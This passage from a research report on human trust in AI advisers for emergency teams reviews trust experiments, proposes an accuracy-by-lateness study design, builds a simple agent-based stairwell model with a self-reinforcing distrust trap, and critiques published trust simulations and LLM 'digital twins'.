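| Working together was compulsory | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that joint action probably makes trust calibration more accurate. They also stress that trust returned to about its initial level only in the two groups without joint action. But the groups with joint action started with higher trust, and all four groups ended between 3.53 and 3.73, with no significant difference between them at any stage. Trust in the joint-action groups may therefore have failed to return to its initial level mainly because that level was higher.

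People who had to work with RescueBot seem to have learned more from both its failures and its successes. The update rule from earlier in this report gives a rough measure of their speed of learning when the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The wrong warning reduced trust by 36% where joint work was compulsory, compared with 20 to 23% in the two groups without joint work. The next correct warning closed 36% of the gap to full trust where joint work was compulsory, compared with 20 to 26% in the other two groups.

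Despite this, the groups followed RescueBot's advice about equally often. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the error from that of time or the apology, because it used only three warnings, always in the same order. In the doctoral thesis *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) calls the result first evidence that joint action helps calibration. The thesis appears to draw on the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the result.

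### Choosing the people, the AI and the incidents

A service running its own experiment must first decide who takes part. Students are easy to recruit and good for finding faults in the software, instructions and scenarios. The final test needs professionals, because the Copenhagen dispatchers and the dermatologists changed their decisions less readily than lay people tend to. It should also include both novices and experts, because weak and strong teams may respond differently to advice.

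Whether to use a scripted or a live AI depends on what the study is testing. A script gives every team the same errors at the same moments, so differences between teams come from the people. Only a live AI can reveal unexpected behaviour, such as the long answers that annoyed the diabetes specialists. A useful compromise is to record the real AI's answers for each scenario, then replay a chosen mixture of correct and wrong ones. The planted errors then resemble those the team will meet later, whereas an invented error may be so absurd that anyone would spot it.

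Time pressure in a simulation has to be similar to that of a real emergency. In the bomb-disposal missions, the clock stopped whenever a team went to a separate area to plan, whereas fire commanders have to plan while the emergency continues. A realistic exercise also keeps other work coming in, such as radio calls and new incidents, because a team with nothing else to do will check the AI more carefully than it would during a busy shift.

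Showing how trust changes takes more than one incident. Teams also improve with practice, which is why the 2023 analysis of the Minecraft messages used only final missions. If each team faces several incidents in a different random order, researchers can separate the effect of practice from the effect of an AI error. As in training, the simulated AI's error rate should be close to the real AI's record, and the organisers should tell professionals afterwards about any errors they added.

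Delays take more care to simulate than errors, because commanders decide at different times. To make advice late for every team, the software can wait until the commander has entered a plan and show the advice 30 seconds later. The decision, such as which stairwell to use, should also be the commander's alone, so that the advice is late for everyone on the team.

### Varying accuracy and lateness separately

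To choose between a more accurate AI and a faster one, a service needs to know how errors and delays each affect trust. None of the team experiments in this section varied accuracy and delay independently. Eloy and colleagues varied reliability and explanations, and the drone footage experiment described earlier changed speed and accuracy together. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams. The timing of advice was not among the most common topics, which were performance, trust, explanations, decision-making and team processes.

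A two-by-two design, which sets each of two factors at two levels to make four groups, would separate the effects of accuracy from those of lateness. *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, by Narayanan and Feigh, used this design for a storm-relief task in which one person managed two AI agents. The agents' maps either agreed or conflicted, and participants either were or were not told beforehand how the agents could disagree. Each agent was wrong half the time, in a random order that was the same for every group. Participants who knew how the agents worked accepted more of their suggestions and made better decisions over time, without slowing down.

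For an emergency team, the two factors would be accuracy and lateness. In one possible design, a dispatcher, an incident commander and a crew leader share one AI through five simulated fires, and it gives them four pieces of advice in each. Depending on the group a team is in, the AI is right in either 18 or 14 of the 20 cases, and either none or half of its advice is late. In the groups with late advice, half of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice arrives late, so teams can't use a delay to judge whether the advice is right. After each fire, the team learns which advice was correct.

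The table shows where trust would settle under the earlier update rule, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Wrong advice counts as a failure throughout. The last two columns differ only in how people treat advice that is correct but late.

| AI | Correct and in time | Trust if correct late advice counts as a failure | Trust if people disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90%, never late | 18 of 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
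| Right 70%, never late | 14 of 20 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Right 90%, half late | 9 of 20 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Right 70%, half late | 7 of 20 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. If people treat late advice as a failure, they will trust the accurate but often late AI less than the punctual but less accurate one (0.29 against 0.54), but if they disregard late advice, they will trust it more (0.69 against 0.54). Twenty pieces of advice may be too few for trust to settle fully, but they should be enough to show which AI people trust more.

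The experiment would need many teams. Three ratings from one team are not three independent results, because the members have seen the same events and talked about them, so the analysis should compare team averages. Suppose these averages vary with a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point trust scale. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is

Teams per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

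By this formula, detecting a 10-point effect of accuracy or of lateness takes 16 × (15 ÷ 10)² = 36 teams at each level of the factor. That makes 72 teams, or 216 people, with 18 teams in each of the four groups. Comparing the second and third rows, with 18 teams each, could then detect a difference of about 14 points. The predicted gap in the table is 25 points if late advice counts as a failure and 15 if people disregard it. Testing whether lateness does more damage to an accurate AI than to an inaccurate one would take about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size. Few services could supply even 72 professional teams, so several would have to pool their exercises.

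The same exercises could test whether distrust of the software spreads within a team. In an extra fire at the end, crew leaders in half the teams, chosen at random, would see a wrong smoke forecast only on their own screens and be left to discover the error. The other crew leaders would see a correct forecast. Everyone would privately rate their trust in the software before the fire and again after the team had talked. If the dispatcher's and the commander's trust falls further in the teams with the wrong forecast, the crew leader's distrust has spread. Radio recordings would show what the crew leader told them.

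## Simulating the team with an agent-based model

Professional teams are scarce, so simulations can help researchers decide which combinations of accuracy, delay and trust to test with them. A computer can simulate thousands of teams overnight. The usual tool is an agent-based model, in which simulated people and machines follow simple rules and the team's behaviour results from their interaction.

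To build an agent-based model of the team, a modeller lists the agents and writes rules for what each does and how its trust changes. The model also needs a clock, because the order and timing of events matter, and an outcome to count, such as how many evacuations used the right stairwell. Because chance affects the results, the modeller runs the model many times. The modeller then changes the assumptions one by one to see which ones the result depends on (a sensitivity test). Finally, the modeller compares the results with data that was not used to set the rules.

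### A commander with five minutes

The smallest useful model has two agents, an incident commander and an AI that recommends one of two stairwells for an evacuation. The AI takes 3 minutes to make a recommendation, the commander then checks it, and the order must go out by minute 5. The check takes 1 minute if the commander's trust is at least 0.5 and 3 minutes if it is lower. The AI is correct 80% of the time, and the commander learns after each fire whether the recommendation was correct.

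Trust follows the earlier update rule, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and late advice counts as a failure.

A commander who trusts the AI finishes the check at minute 4, in time to use the advice, while one who distrusts it finishes at minute 6, after the order has gone out. The table shows the results for a commander whose trust starts at 0.6 and whose AI makes only one error, in the first fire.

| Fire | Trust before | Check finished | AI right? | Counts as | Trust after |
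|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | Minute 4 | No | Failure | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.48 | Minute 6 | Yes, but late | Failure | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38 | Minute 6 | Yes, but late | Failure | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.31 | Minute 6 | Yes, but late | Failure | 0.25 |

Low trust reinforces itself. A commander who distrusts the AI takes longer to check its advice, which makes the advice late. The commander then blames the AI for the delay that the checking caused, and trusts it even less.

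As in the earlier example of a commander who stops consulting the AI, one who starts at 0.9 falls below 0.5 straight away only after three errors in a row. But trust drifts down towards 0.67 over time, and from there two errors in a row are enough. Following every possible sequence of right and wrong advice gives the share of commanders in the trap:

| Recommendations so far | Trapped, starting at 0.6 | Trapped, starting at 0.9 |
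|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 34% | 5% |
| 10 | 46% | 14% |

Larger models have too many possible sequences to follow, so modellers estimate such shares from repeated runs in which errors occur at random. With 100 runs, the 34% could come out as much as 9 points too high or low, and with 10,000 runs, as much as 1 point. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct a wrong rule in the model.

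### Changing the assumptions

The trap exists only if the AI takes between 2 and 4 minutes to give its advice. If it took only 2 minutes, even the slow check would end by minute 5 and nobody would be trapped. If it took more than 4, its advice would be late for everyone. In this model, a service would therefore gain more from making the AI one minute faster than from making it modestly more accurate.

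It also depends on how much each failure lowers trust. With the smaller changes in trust that fit the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues (a = 0.05 and b = 0.06), a commander who starts at 0.6 falls below 0.5 after three errors in a row, and one who starts at 0.9 does so after ten. A debriefing could also help. If it persuades the commander in the table to count the second fire's late advice as a success, trust rises from 0.48 to 0.53 and the next check is quick again. After another failure, it would take two such successes to make the check quick again.

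The service could instead let the AI act without the check. That removes the delay, but every error now goes through. Suppose a check catches half of the AI's errors, and a commander who rejects the wrong stairwell picks the right one. Commanders who check in time then evacuate by the right stairwell in 90% of fires (80% plus half of 20%). Trapped commanders decide alone and, as in the earlier timing example, choose well 55% of the time. The AI by itself is right in 80%. If q is the share of commanders in the trap, the check is worth keeping as long as

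90 − 35q > 80

which means as long as q is below 29%. Over the first ten fires, commanders who start at 0.6 average 80% with the check, the same as the AI alone. Those who start at 0.9 average 88%. So the same check is worthless for one group and valuable for the other, and removing it for everybody would hurt the commanders who use it well.

Parts of the model can be tested against existing data. With the smaller values of a and b, the rule puts the three groups in the experiment by Yang and colleagues in the right order but predicts final trust 3 to 9 points out of 100 too high, which is tolerable for a rule with two parameters. The check times of 1 and 3 minutes, which the model needs to produce the trap, have no such support.

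### When colleagues pass on their trust

To model a team rather than a single commander, suppose that the commander and the dispatcher talk after each fire, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other's level of trust. If the commander is at 0.48 and the dispatcher at 0.80, they move to 0.56 and 0.72, which gets the commander out of the trap. If the commander is at 0.40 and the dispatcher at 0.50, they move to 0.425 and 0.475, which leaves both in the trap. Talking can spread either confidence or doubt, depending on the two people's initial levels of trust.

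Guo, Yang and Shi's Trust Inference and Propagation model (2024) is more developed. It applies Bayesian inference, a standard method of revising beliefs as evidence arrives, to teams with several people and several robots. Each person's trust in a robot depends on their direct experience and on what they learn from teammates. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, calls it the first mathematical framework for such teams, but objects that nobody has systematically checked it against the pooled results of many experiments.

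The simplest Bayesian belief about an AI consists of two counts, its successes and its failures. A commander whose experience amounts to 6 successes and 4 failures has a trust of 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. One more failure makes it 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55. If the commander only heard about that failure from a colleague, they might count it as half a failure, which gives 6 ÷ 10.5, or 0.57. A commander with 60 successes and 40 failures also starts at 0.60, but one more failure only lowers their trust to 0.59.

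This affects how easily a commander falls into the trap. Under the update rule, one error takes a commander from 0.60 to 0.48, whatever their experience. Under the Bayesian version, which uses counts, the commander with ten past cases needs three errors in a row to fall below 0.5, and the one with a hundred needs 21. If a service's veterans keep trusting the AI after errors that make newcomers distrust it, the service has some reason to prefer the Bayesian version.

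### Automation in a loop of four stages

A model of a whole response also has to include the steps before the advice. Dert, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) propose a concept for such a model in *What to Automate, When, and Why?*, a paper presented at ISCRAM, a conference on information systems for crisis response. They treat sensing, analysis, sharing and deciding as a loop that repeats throughout a crisis. In their concept, automation affects how long each pass through the loop takes, how reliable it is and how much people trust it. The concept also places the agents in a social network and covers levels of automation and the organisation's functions.

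Dert and colleagues built a minimal model as a proof of concept. They report that the automation regime, the forecast horizon (how far ahead the AI predicts) and the arrangement of trust all affect performance. They offer the model as a starting point for exploring how effects cascade, how authority shifts and how teams trade human control for performance. It is the closest published match to the questions an emergency service would ask, but a service cannot use this proof of concept to choose a level of automation.

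The stairwell example shows why the forecast horizon belongs in such a model. Suppose the AI forecasts five minutes further ahead. The commander then has 10 minutes instead of 5, but the AI is right only 70% of the time because distant forecasts are harder. Both the quick and the slow check now finish in time, and nobody is trapped. If checks still catch half the errors, everyone uses the right stairwell in 85% of fires. With the shorter horizon, the average over ten fires was 80% for commanders whose trust started at 0.6 and 88% for those who started at 0.9. The best horizon therefore depends on the team's initial trust, and this dependence would be hard to guess without working through the loop.

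Delays between people matter as well as delays in the software. *An Agent-based Exploration of Information Sharing for Adaptation in Crisis Response* describes a simulation in which agents share information late and build their own decision-making structures as conditions change. Horizontal delays, between people at the same level, led the agents to expand their hierarchy earlier. Vertical delays, between levels, slowed decisions. An AI that shortens analysis by two minutes may achieve little if its forecast then takes ten minutes to get from the control room to the commander.

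Tina Comes, who co-wrote the ISCRAM paper, uses the term "optimisation cascades" in *Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) for systems that gather data, analyse them, decide and carry out the decision by themselves. Comes worries that each decision changes the situation and the information that comes next, so people may drift from their original purpose without noticing. In a fire, for example, an AI that has already sent most crews to the north side will receive most of its new reports from there.

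### A simulated team of people and robots

Kalluri's model is much more detailed than the stairwell example. It simulates teams of 2 to 10 people and robots that move around a square space and work on tasks. Each tick of the clock stands for about a minute, and a typical run lasts 2,000 ticks, or about 33 hours.

Each simulated person has a trust level from 0 to 100, along with expertise, stress, a general tendency to trust and a record of experience with robots. Each robot has set levels of reliability, transparency, warmth and communication frequency. Tasks vary in difficulty, in whether they require a person and a robot to work together, and in how visible the result is. At every tick, the agents look for tasks, work on them and find partners when needed. Robots sometimes send a status message to people nearby. People then revise their trust based on the results they have seen, with a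 gain rate of 1.5 and a loss rate of 2.0.

To validate the model, Kalluri varied eight characteristics one at a time, ran it 500 times for each, and calculated how strongly each correlated with trust. Kalluri used a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) of trust in robots as the benchmark. The brackets show the range in which the true correlation plausibly lies.

| Characteristic | Benchmark correlation with trust | Kalluri's model | Inside the range? |
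|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's reliability | 0.60 [0.54 to 0.65] | 0.59 | Yes |
| Robot's transparency | 0.45 [0.37 to 0.52] | 0.38 | Yes |
| Robot's communication | 0.45 [0.37 to 0.52] | 0.41 | Yes |
| Robot's warmth | 0.45 [0.37 to 0.52] | 0.34 | No |
| Person's expertise | 0.27 [0.17 to 0.36] | 0.14 | No |
| Person's tendency to trust | 0.22 [0.14 to 0.30] | 0.15 | Yes |
| Person's experience with robots | 0.22 [0.14 to 0.30] | 0.06 | No |
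| Share of joint tasks | 0.27 [0.15 to 0.38] | 0.39 | No |

Four of the eight fall inside. Kalluri also reports that the model ranks the characteristics in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.833, though the eight pairs in the table give about 0.79. Both the count and the ranking look more informative than they are, because the eight comparisons use only five benchmark results. Transparency, communication and warmth share a single figure for "robot attributes", so the benchmark can't be used to rank them against each other.

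A correlation in a simulation also depends on how widely the modeller varies the characteristic. Kalluri varied reliability from 10% to 100%, but the people in the original experiments did not meet robots spread evenly over that range. The same rules would normally give a weaker correlation over a narrower range, such as 60% to 90%, and the close match of 0.59 to 0.60 would disappear.

### Whether the validation is circular

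The comparison is partly circular because Kalluri also used the meta-analysis to build the model. Kalluri set the gain rate to fit its "trust trajectories", took from it the assumption that a failure weighs 1.5 times as much as a success, and chose the loss rate to produce a ratio between 1.3 and 1.7. Adjusting two or three numbers can't make all eight correlations fit, and four of them didn't. But the four that did are weak evidence that the model would predict results for a new team. For stronger evidence, Kalluri would have to set the rates from one group of experiments and predict the results of another.

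Kalluri describes the benchmark inconsistently, as 69 studies with 7,769 participants in one place and 142 studies with 7,458 participants in another. The second pair adds up the studies and participants in the benchmark's six categories, so any study that appears in two categories counts twice. The published summary of the meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), confirms the three broad groups of influences (human, robot and context) but gives neither a sample size nor a ratio of 1.5. The number 69 may have come from its predecessor, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), which used 69 correlations from far fewer than 69 studies.

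The ratio of 1.5 was also a problem in the simulation. Kalluri divided the total trust people lost during a run by the total they gained, and got 0.53 when robots were 30% reliable and 0.13 when they were 90% reliable. The paper presents this as a discovery that a single failure can affect trust more than a single success without trust falling overall.

At 90% reliability, the simulated figure of 0.13 is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. One failure for every nine successes, with failures weighted 1.5 times, gives 1.5 ÷ 9, or 0.17. At 30% reliability, the same calculation gives 1.5 × 70 ÷ 30, or 3.5, almost seven times the simulated figure. Something other than the robots' results must have been raising trust, and their status messages are a likely candidate, because communication alone accounted for 20% of the variation in trust. A service would want to know whether its own dispatchers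 would come to trust an AI that fails 70% of the time but keeps them informed.

### High trust in a robot that fails

Kalluri compares five scenarios, each with five people and five robots. The team with unreliable robots ended with the highest trust, 73.2 out of 100, although it successfully completed only 33.4% of its tasks. The team with the best robots ended with the lowest trust, 38.2. Kalluri concludes that trust and performance can diverge, and warns of dangerous overtrust.

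The starting values explain most of this. Kalluri set initial trust at 70 for the team with unreliable robots and at 20 for the team with the best robots.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start | Trust at end | Change | Tasks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
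| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |

The paradox disappears in the column of changes, where trust rose more for more reliable robots and least for the unreliable ones. After 33 simulated hours, each team's trust still mostly reflected its starting value. To separate the effect of reliability from that of starting trust, Kalluri would have to start all five teams at the same level.

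Oddly, trust in the unreliable robots rose slightly, although it should have fallen. Under the update rule used for the stairwell, trust in an AI that succeeds in 33.4% of cases would settle at about 0.20, or 20 out of 100. The two models make opposite predictions about the same team, and an exercise with a deliberately poor AI could show which is right within a day.

Whether the team overtrusts the robot also depends on the benchmark. Kalluri compares trust with the robot's reliability setting, so the baseline team appears to undertrust by about 11 points. Compared with the share of tasks that succeeded, the same team overtrusts by about 8 points. Task success also depends on the people, so neither benchmark is plainly right. But a trust warning is a poor basis for retraining anyone if changing the benchmark reverses it.

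Transparency, warmth and communication each clearly changed trust in the simulation, but each explained at most 3% of the variation in task success and productivity. Kalluri also suggests that these factors might improve performance through trust, but if trust had much influence on performance in this model, performance would have changed along with it. The robots' 90% reliability is a simpler explanation for the "trust recovery" team's high success rate. The model, whose code is public, may still be useful for studying how trust forms, but it is less suitable for finding out whether trust helps a team do its work.

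### 24,000 simulated drivers

*When to Trust the Machine* (Hani, Margondai and colleagues, 2026) used a larger simulation, with no human participants, to study what an AI should display. Each of 24,000 simulated drivers made 1,000 decisions with advice from an automated driving assistant that was right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. The assistant gave no explanation, only its confidence, only a short reason, or its confidence, a short reason and its uncertainty together.

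The gap between trust and the assistant's reliability averaged 0.454 without explanations and 0.261 with the fullest ones, a reduction of 42.5%. With the fullest explanations, drivers followed the advice in 42.9% of decisions, up from 17.6% without any, and each decision took 5.8% longer. Hani and colleagues conclude that transparency is vital for calibrated trust and matters more than the AI's reliability.

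Some of these results follow from how the simulation was programmed. The simulated drivers learned three times as fast from errors (a rate of 0.30) as from successes (0.10). If their trust follows the same form of rule as the stairwell model, it should settle at 0.33, 0.44 and 0.75 for the three levels of reliability. With full transparency it reached 0.58, 0.69 and 0.86, which is close to what the rule gives when errors and successes have nearly the same weight. Transparency in this simulation therefore seems to cancel most of the extra weight of errors. That is a reasonable guess about people, but simulating it 24 million times doesn't test it. Trust also fell faster after errors than it rose after successes, which Hani and colleagues count as a confirmation, although they had written that into the rules.

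Experiments with people have been less encouraging. Eloy and colleagues found that the explanations they tested did not measurably change how often students accepted the agent's placements, let alone produce a 2.4-fold increase.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Without explanations, the drivers rejected about 824 of every 1,000 recommendations. The assistant was wrong in about 267 of every 1,000 cases, averaged over the three versions, so at least 557 of the rejected recommendations must have been correct. Yet Hani and colleagues, who define undertrust errors as rejections of correct advice, report only 16.3 per 1,000 decisions. Accuracy was 72.1% with the fullest explanations, while always following the assistant would have given 73.3%.

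Tests of statistical significance do not help here, because almost any difference is significant with 24,000 simulated drivers. These tests guard against mistaking a chance result for a real effect, but a modeller can remove chance results by running the simulation longer. The remaining uncertainty is whether the model's rules are realistic.

Hani and colleagues assumed that drivers take longest to decide when their trust is close to the threshold for accepting advice, and decide quickly when it is far above or below. Any model of emergency advice should include this assumption. In the stairwell model, all distrustful commanders are slow. Under Hani and colleagues' assumption, a commander with trust of 0.48 would take a long time to decide, while one with trust of 0.10 would dismiss the recommendation in seconds. A faster AI would not help in the second case, because the commander would still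 ignore its advice.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

A researcher can ask a language model to play the commander instead of writing rules for trust. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) call such stand-ins human digital twins in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*. They cost less than volunteers, need no recruiting and can repeat a scenario as often as the researcher likes. The researcher can also set a twin's personality, such as its general tendency to trust machines, which isn't possible with a real person. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to whole teams in an interactive two-dimensional environment.

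Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not understand a trust questionnaire as people do, or may handle its number scale badly. One workaround is to ask for a rating from 1 to 10 and convert it, but people's answers change with the scale, so the converted figures may not be comparable. Twins may also answer a repeated questionnaire more consistently than people, who get tired of it, so their data would be tidier but less like those from a person at the end of a long exercise.

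Representing time is the most serious problem in using digital twins to study late advice. According to Nguyen and colleagues, many digital twins represent the order of events but not their duration. Such a twin can represent that a recommendation came after the decision, but not the three minutes beforehand, with a crew calling on the radio. The researcher would have to add the duration and the pressure separately, and would again be writing rules about how waiting affects trust.

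To find out what a convincing twin must reproduce, Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations between real players from the DARPA programme that also ran the Minecraft rescue missions. They looked for links between the emotional tone of the team's messages and the players' trust in the AI. Agreeing with teammates and making suggestions had different effects, and suggestions seemed to go with lower trust and poorer coordination. These links can have many causes, but the twins can still be tested against them.

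A good test would replay an experiment with known results, such as the Copenhagen trial, and see whether the twins also lose most of the benefit of the warnings. The experiment would have to be recent or unpublished, because a language model may have been trained on reports of older ones and could repeat the result without behaving like a dispatcher. Copies of one model may also be more alike than the dispatchers on a real shift. Current models are far better than those of 2024 and will probably play a commander more convincingly, which makes it more tempting to skip the comparison with people.

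### Choosing what to test with real teams

A simulation works out the consequences of its assumptions, which is useful because people are bad at following a feedback loop in their heads. Few would guess that an AI that is right four times in five could lose the trust of nearly half the commanders within ten fires. The stairwell model also suggests an experiment. The trap should appear when the AI takes 3 minutes but not when it takes 2, and it should mainly affect commanders whose trust starts near 0.6. A service could run both speeds in its exercises with the same recommendations, and compare only the commanders whose first trust ratings were in the middle of the scale.

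The service should also time the checks. If distrustful commanders take no longer than trusting ones, the service will have learned from a few exercises that there is no trap. If they take much longer, the service can rerun the model with its own times and learning rates.

A simulation can't show behaviour that its author left out. A real commander who is short of time might skip the check, ask a deputy to do it or open both stairwells. Wagner and Zimmermann (2026), in *Emergent Patterns*, argue for building crisis simulations from observed behaviour, because realistic agents require an understanding of how people act. Comes raises the deeper difficulty that people in a crisis work out what the problem is as they go, and their aims change with their understanding of it. A model that scores every run by the share of people who took the right stairwell can't represent a commander's decision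 that nobody should use the stairs.

A vendor may offer a simulation as evidence that teams will trust its AI the right amount. The service should ask which data the vendor used to set the simulation's rules and which other data it used to check them. It should also ask the vendor to rerun the simulation with a different starting level of trust, because in Kalluri's scenarios that level determined which team appeared to trust its robots most.
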